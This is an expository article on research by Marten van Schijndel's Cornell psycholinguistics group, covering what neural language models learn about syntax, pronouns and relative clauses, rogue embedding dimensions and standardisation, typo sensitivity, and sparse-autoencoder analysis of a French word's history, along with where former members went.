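In the filler-gap dependency "What does Leslie like?", "what" is the object of "like" but stands at the front. English does not allow every phrase to move this way. "Leslie likes Robin's painting" is grammatical, but "Whose does Leslie like painting?" is not. Linguists have tried to explain many such restrictions, known as islands, with a few general constraints. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020), in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, used priming to look for four of these constraints in five of the 2019 networks. In response to Kodner and Gupta, they compared the results with priming from scrambled sentences.

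Acceptable and unacceptable sentences primed each other more than scrambled ones did. Both kinds begin with a displaced phrase, so Bhattacharya and van Schijndel concluded that the networks had a general representation of filler-gap dependencies. But nearly all the sentences were questions, so some of the effect may come from adapting to questions in general.

They found no evidence that the networks had learned any of the four constraints. If a network had learned one, sentences that obey it should prime each other more than they prime sentences that break it. For two constraints, the opposite happened. For a third, subjacency, which blocks a phrase from moving past certain occupied positions, unrelated filler-gap sentences primed more strongly than sentences that broke the same constraint.

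The fourth, discourse linking, makes "Which book did Will ask why John read?" more acceptable than "What did Will ask why John read?" Sentences with this property did prime each other, but they also shared the word "which". The networks assigned them higher average surprisal than the versions with "what", the reverse of human judgments. The average covered whole sentences, so the extra noun may have contributed to the difference.

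Later studies disagree about how general such knowledge is. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) found that language models expect a gap less strongly inside an island, and took this as evidence that learners can acquire these restrictions from text without innate knowledge of them. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, found that models could tell grammatical examples from ungrammatical ones but relied on superficial properties of the text. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) located models' internal mechanisms for one construction and tested whether they also work for others. As the title indicates, some of the structure is shared. The 2020 result therefore seems to describe small recurrent networks better than language models in general.

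### Which noun does the clause describe?

Forrest Davis, then a doctoral student at Cornell, wrote three papers with van Schijndel on cases that grammar alone does not settle. The first, *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment* (2020), used sentences such as "Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teacher that was divorced". English speakers usually take the teacher to be divorced, while Spanish speakers, given the same sentence in Spanish, usually choose the nephew.

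Davis and van Schijndel made one of two nouns plural and measured surprisal at the verb that followed. If "was" is less surprising after "the nephews of the teacher that" than after "the nephew of the teachers that", the network tends to link the clause to the nearer noun. Five English networks did so, with an average difference of 0.77 in surprisal. Five Spanish networks also did so in a large set of sentences, with a difference of 0.21, but showed no clear tendency either way in the sentences from the original human experiment.

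The English result looks humanlike but probably is not. In "Everybody ignored the boy that the girls hated that was boring", only the boy can be boring, yet the networks still favoured a verb that agreed with the nearer noun, by 1.15. They could have learned to favour the farther noun, since networks trained on an artificial language did so whenever at least half of its relative clauses described that noun. But clauses that clearly describe the nearer noun are more frequent than those that describe the farther one, by 69% in Spanish Wikipedia and 21% in a collection of Spanish news. Spanish readers' preference therefore does not match what Spanish writers most often produce.

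### Pronouns and the causes of events

The second paper, *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020), was about implicit causality, the tendency of some verbs to suggest who caused an event. In "Sally frightened Mary because she was so terrifying", "she" usually refers to Sally, but if the verb is "feared", it usually refers to Mary.

Davis and van Schijndel tested 246 such verbs. Each sentence mentioned a man and a woman, so the pronoun's gender showed which of them it referred to. The verb had almost no effect on 25 recurrent networks, and the only detectable difference was 0.02 bits. Transformer-XL, trained on the same text, showed the human pattern only for pronouns that referred to the subject. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, showed it whether the pronoun referred to the subject or the object.

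These verbs also affect how people interpret relative clauses. In "Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who was routinely letting food go to waste", readers expect a reason for the scolding, so they connect the clause to the chef more easily than they do after "studied with". None of the models showed a reliable effect of the verb. The recurrent networks never favoured the farther noun ("chef" in this example). Transformer-XL favoured it in 25% of sentences with verbs like "scolded" and 27% of the others. GPT-2 XL did so in 23% and 9%, a difference in the same direction as in people, but the materials came from only 12 pairs of sentences and the statistical test showed no influence of the verb.

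Inside both transformers, however, the representation of "who" was more similar to that of "chef" after "scolded". This difference disappeared by the final layers, which determine the prediction. The models had therefore learned information that they did not use to predict the next word.

### Knowledge that the output hides

The third paper, *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (2021), tried to reveal such unused knowledge. Davis and van Schijndel tested BERT and RoBERTa models of English, Chinese, Spanish and Italian on sentences like "the man admired the woman because ___ was there". The English and Chinese models showed the effect of implicit causality on pronouns. The Spanish and Italian models showed little or none, although people show it in many languages.

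Spanish and Italian speakers usually leave out subject pronouns, so a model trained on either language tends to predict no pronoun. Davis and van Schijndel suspected that this tendency was masking the effect of the verb. They inserted the missing pronouns into about 4,000 ordinary sentences in each language, none of which contained the test verbs, and briefly trained the models on the edited sentences. The table shows the average probability that an Italian BERT model gave each pronoun.

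| Pronoun and verb type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the object, verb favours the object | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Refers to the object, verb favours the subject | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Refers to the subject, verb favours the subject | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Refers to the subject, verb favours the object | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The differences between verb types grew from 0.02 to 0.06 or 0.07. Training on the same sentences without the added pronouns had no such effect. But the ratio of the first row to the second stayed at about 1.1, which supports the idea that the preference already existed and the new training mainly made pronouns more probable.

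The reverse procedure also worked. When Davis and van Schijndel removed subject pronouns from English and Chinese training sentences, the verb had a weaker effect. The Spanish results were less clear, and one of the two models showed no sign of the effect before or after. Davis and van Schijndel concluded that a model can fail because it has not learned a constraint or because it gives too much weight to a competing one.

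### Does text leave out what readers need?

From the Spanish result, Davis and van Schijndel argued more broadly that text records what people produce, but understanding it may draw on more than production does. They cited work by Andrew Kehler and Hannah Rohde, who found that speakers rely on grammar and the current topic, while listeners also consider how one statement explains or follows from another. If so, text alone gives a model only some of the preferences it needs. In its strongest form, the argument implies that no amount of text would make a model interpret sentences as people do.

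The evidence for the strong form is limited. The English networks also failed on the sentence about the boring boy, where grammar allows only one answer, so they had not properly learned which nouns a relative clause can describe. The effect of "scolded" is another difficulty because people show it when they complete sentences as well as when they read them, so text should contain traces of it. The models did encode the distinction internally, so the problem seems to lie in how they used it. Davis and van Schijndel themselves suggested a different training objective, such as predicting how statements relate to each other.

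Some later evidence fits the weaker claim that comprehension data add something useful. The GPT-2 models that Yoshida and colleagues trained partly on human reading times captured garden-path effects that the original models had not. The success of current chatbots does not settle the question, because developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, which are a record of comprehension.

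### Van Schijndel's position and the case for optimism

In these papers, van Schijndel and colleagues criticise the usual way of training language models, but they do not claim that neural networks cannot learn grammar. They repeatedly found some grammatical knowledge, though they doubted that it was abstract enough and that more text alone would improve it. Van Schijndel gave invited talks at Georgia Tech and the University of Chicago in late 2021 on the limits of statistical learning for working out linguistic representations and processing, according to C.Psyd's news page. Van Schijndel appears to have made no public statement on AI risk, alignment or governance.

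Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald are more optimistic about what language models can teach linguists. Their article "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models" drew commentaries from several disciplines. In their reply, "You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!" (2026), they identify two common mistakes. One is to assume that language models cannot be linguistically competent because they are statistical models that learn from strings of words. The other is to assume that research on language models can tell us no more about language than it does now.

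The second criticism applies to the 2019 forecast, which extrapolated the progress of one kind of network far beyond the data. The first criticism fits van Schijndel's work less well, because the argument about Spanish concerns what writers put into text and would matter for any system that learned from text alone.

*Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), which cites Futrell and Mahowald's original article, holds that language models and generative linguistics, the tradition that describes grammar as a system of formal rules, are more compatible than they appear. Davis and van Schijndel's 2021 paper on pronouns combines the two. It uses the idea of competing, ranked constraints from Optimality Theory, a generative theory, to explain why the Italian models had appeared to have learned so little.

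## Who has worked in the Cornell group, and what else does it study?

Forrest Davis wrote the papers on pronouns and relative clauses as a member of van Schijndel's group, C.Psyd (Computational Psycholinguistics Discussions). The group is within linguistics and has ties to two larger Cornell groups, the Computational Linguistics Lab and the Natural Language Processing Group. Members of C.Psyd study the strategies neural networks use, partly to learn when people might use the same ones.

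In October 2025, C.Psyd listed two other faculty members, Helena Aparicio and Eun Seo Jo, along with eight doctoral students and six undergraduates. They study much besides garden paths and agreement. John Starr works on how the sounds of words affect sentence processing, and has studied "mind rhymes", in which a verse sets up a rhyme and then breaks it for comic effect. Kihyo Park studies Korean sentences with two subject-like nouns, and Jacob Matthews studies literary language and the internal representations of language models. The group also runs workshops, including one in 2022 on computational models of meaning and one in Rochester in 2023 on how people and machines represent events.

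### Where former members went

Davis completed a doctorate in 2022 and names van Schijndel as primary adviser. Davis's CV lists a year as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, then an assistant professorship in computer science at Colgate University from 2023. Grusha Prasad, who led the 2019 priming study, teaches in the same department. Davis's dissertation, *On the Limitations of Data*, collects cases in which models trained on text differ from people. Davis also gave a 2024 talk in Toronto titled "Neural Language Models are not Models of Human Linguistic Knowledge".

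William Timkey finished a linguistics degree at Cornell in 2020 and worked there for another year as a researcher with van Schijndel before starting a doctorate at New York University under Tal Linzen. In 2023 Timkey and Linzen built a language model with a limited memory, which reproduced some of the confusion people have when a sentence contains several similar words. The large eye-tracking study of garden-path sentences came later.

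Debasmita Bhattacharya worked with van Schijndel on filler-gap dependencies while studying computer science at Cornell. On the personal page *About me*, Bhattacharya describes doctoral research with Julia Hirschberg at Columbia University on why and how speakers switch between languages, and a technical fellowship with Columbia AI Alignment.

Fangcong Yin, who graduated in 2023, lists van Schijndel as adviser on a project about summaries. Yin started a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and has since transferred to New York University. Yin's recent papers are about reasoning in large language models. One found that writing out intermediate steps helps the models mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems.

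Other alumni went to Amazon, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and doctoral programmes in computer science and linguistics. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, left for Stanford in 2020 after publishing a study of word representations that the group soon re-examined.

### How similar are two words?

A neural language model represents each word in its sentence as a list of numbers, called a contextual embedding. "Bank" therefore gets one list in "river bank" and another in "piggy bank". Researchers often compare two such lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity and treat a high value as a sign of similar meaning:

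cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here d is the number of dimensions (how many numbers each list contains), and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and lists at right angles have a similarity of 0.

One large dimension can outweigh the rest. For (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), multiplying the matching numbers gives 0, 0 and 100. Each list has a length of √101, so the similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the third number, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0.

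In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh reported that almost any two words look nearly identical by this measure in the final layer of GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few dimensions of the embedding caused this. Because cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, they could calculate how much each one contributed. They sampled 500,000 random pairs of words or word pieces from Wikipedia and ran them through four transformers, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. For comparison, they included two older systems, Word2Vec and GloVe, which give a word the same embedding in every sentence. For each transformer, the table shows the layer in which random pairs looked most alike.

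| Model | Average similarity of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% |

Timkey and van Schijndel called these dimensions "rogue". In the final layer of XLNet, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero.

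The rogue dimensions changed which pairs of words looked similar. A dimension with the same large value for every word would be less harmful, because it would raise all similarities together and the other dimensions would still determine the differences between pairs. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones. For the final layer of XLNet, the figure was 3%. For GPT-2's final layer, it was 82% after removing one dimension but only 23% after removing three. For Word2Vec, it was more than 99% after removing one.

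Cosine similarity might still be a fair measure if the models' predictions depended mainly on those few dimensions. To check, Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's share of the similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Across the models, removing a rogue dimension often affected predictions more than removing an ordinary one, but far less than its share of the similarity would suggest. Many of the rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of words in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for words elsewhere.

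The remedy they recommended is standardisation, which needs no retraining. For each dimension, it subtracts the average μ over a large sample of words and divides by the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Subtracting the average removes a large constant value, and dividing by the standard deviation puts all dimensions on the same scale. The second step matters because some rogue dimensions also vary enormously. Subtracting the average alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

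Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the similarities with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising the embeddings improved the match in every layer except the early layers of BERT. After standardisation, the later layers matched the ratings at least as well as the middle ones. Bommasani and colleagues had found that the final layers bore little relation to human ratings, which suggested that word meaning is lost as models compute a prediction. The standardised embeddings showed that the later layers still contain this information.

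This casts some doubt on one of the group's own findings. Davis and van Schijndel reported in 2020 that the effect of verbs like "scolded" on the representation of "who" disappeared by the final layers, but they used a measure equivalent to cosine similarity, so the effect may have been present but hidden. Timkey and van Schijndel did not settle this, because they tested word meaning instead. The models' failure to use the verb when predicting the next word is a separate result, based on probabilities rather than similarity.

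### What are the rogue dimensions for?

Later studies suggest that these dimensions matter more than the word "rogue" implies. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) linked them to how often words occur in text. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) found that they remain when developers train a model further for a particular task, and that one of them can be enough to perform the task with few errors.

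Macocco, Graichen and colleagues give the most specific explanation so far in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025). They found outlier dimensions in the last layer of many modern language models and traced them to a simple strategy of always predicting frequent words. When a frequent word would not fit the context, the other dimensions counterbalance the outliers.

That is hard to reconcile with the tiny effect of removing such dimensions from GPT-2 and XLNet, unless the dimensions play different roles in different models. But it is further evidence against using raw cosine similarity to measure meaning. If a few dimensions mainly promote frequent words and also dominate the similarity score, the score will depend little on what a particular word means.

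### One wrong letter

Standardisation corrects the scale of the dimensions, but an embedding may still contain much besides meaning. Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) tested this in *Semantics or spelling?* by replacing one random letter in each of about 68,000 words and comparing the embeddings before and after. A reader still understands "close enmugh to the Earth" as "close enough to the Earth". If embeddings mainly represent meaning, and the model has enough context to work out the intended word, a typo should barely change the embedding.

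According to the slides for *Semantics or Spelling?*, changing one character could reduce similarity by 60%. Matthews and colleagues ran the comparison with and without 100 words of context. They also used a measure based on the rank order of the numbers, which limits the influence of rogue dimensions.

A word's embedding shifted more if the word originally had fewer tokens, the units into which a model divides text during tokenisation. Common words are often a single token. GPT-2 reads "contenders" as one token but splits "contelders" into "cont", "e", "ld" and "ers", so one wrong letter replaces the entire input for that word. A word that already consists of several tokens can keep some of them after the change. This is a problem for researchers who use embeddings to represent meaning, because most English words in the study had only one or two tokens.

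*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) supports this explanation with newer models. In its experiments, corrupting whole words made 18 large language models deteriorate in nearly the same way. Corrupting single characters affected the models differently, because each tokeniser splits a misspelled word in its own way. A changed character disturbed the sequence of tokens far more than a missing word did.

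### The history of a French word

The weaknesses of cosine similarity affect researchers who use embeddings to trace how words change over time. The usual method averages or groups a word's embeddings from each period and compares the results. In *Disentangling language change*, Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues (2025) tried an alternative on the French word "indigène" and its plural. The word resembles English "indigenous", but it also became a legal category under French colonial rule, and from 1881 to 1946 France developed a separate body of law for people it classed as "indigènes".

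The team, which included van Schijndel and scholars of French, extracted 210,305 sentences containing the word from about 71,000 French National Library volumes published between 1825 and 1950. They used CamemBERT, a French version of RoBERTa, to compute an embedding of the word in each sentence.

They analysed the embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates an embedding into a longer list of features, sets nearly all of them to zero, and tries to rebuild the original from the few that remain:

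h = TopK(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d h + b_d

Here x is the embedding, h is the list of features, x̂ is the rebuilt embedding, and the W and b terms are numbers that the network adjusts in training to make x̂ close to x. TopK keeps the k largest features. In the most interpretable version, x had 1,024 numbers and h had 4,096, of which only eight could be active at once. This limit makes each feature more likely to stand for one recognisable kind of use.

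OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature after comparing five sentences that activated it strongly with five that did not activate it. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the description fitted six other sentences, half of which activated the feature. Only 281 of the 4,096 features, about 7%, passed a strict threshold. If GPT-4o-mini had guessed at random, it would have got all six sentences right for about 64 features, so some of the 281 descriptions may have passed by luck.

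The features matched the expected history. Botanical uses, as in "native plants", declined after 1875, while uses connected with colonial administration and law rose sharply towards the end of the century. The features differed more the further apart two periods were, but the average embeddings of all five periods were almost identical by cosine similarity.

Matthews and colleagues had predicted the main trend from known history, so finding it mostly serves as a check on the method. The unexpected features are better evidence of the method's usefulness. One picked out "indigenous" sugar, meaning sugar made from beets in France rather than sugar from abroad or the colonies. Another picked out local priests in Catholic missions in China. The data are uneven across periods, with 4,942 sentences from 1851–1875 and 92,767 from 1901–1925. The features also show the word's growing pejorative sense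 only indirectly.

Sparse features do not always improve on ordinary embeddings. *ChronoLens* (2026) compared several ways of measuring change across languages against independent linguistic statistics. Its own sparse representations correlated with those statistics at 0.72, but pooled features from a sparse autoencoder correlated at only 0.28, about the same as ordinary embeddings (0.29). The benefit seems to depend on how researchers build and combine the features.

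### Word order, code-switching and summaries

Other projects use language models to study the choices that speakers and writers make. Hindi allows the phrases before a verb to appear in several orders. Ranjan, van Schijndel and colleagues (2022) studied this choice in *Dual Mechanism Priming Effects in Hindi Word Order*. They took sentences from a collection of Hindi text, generated alternative orders with the same meaning, and trained a statistical model to pick out the order the writer had used. They measured priming, the influence of earlier sentences, with one model that tracked repeated words and another that adapted to recent structures, as in van Schijndel and Linzen's work on reading. Repeated words and repeated structures affected different classes of verbs, which suggests that priming has more than one mechanism.

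Bhattacharya and van Schijndel studied code-switching, which means alternating between languages within a conversation or text, in Chinese-English bilinguals. In *Code-switching in text and speech reveals information-theoretic audience design* (2024), they concluded that bilinguals switch partly for the benefit of their audience. Bhattacharya has continued this research at Columbia. Bhattacharya, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined how speakers who mix English with Mandarin, Hindi or Spanish become more alike as they talk.

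Matt Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel examined systems that were supposed to summarise articles in new words. According to C.Psyd's *News* in 2021, the systems' summarising was "extremely shallow", and they often imitated systems that simply copy passages. The systems studied predate chatbots that can readily rephrase a text. In *Linguistic Compression in Single-Sentence Human-Written Summaries* (2023), Yin and van Schijndel found that the summaries had a more varied vocabulary than the articles. Readers' preferences matched the writers' choices in how they changed grammar and the forms of words, but not in how varied their vocabulary was.

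As of January 2026, van Schijndel's most recent paper in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, was the study of "indigène". Students have presented newer work at conferences. Ashlyn Winship's CV lists two 2025 presentations on implicit instruments, the tools that a sentence implies without naming, such as the knife in "She sliced the bread".
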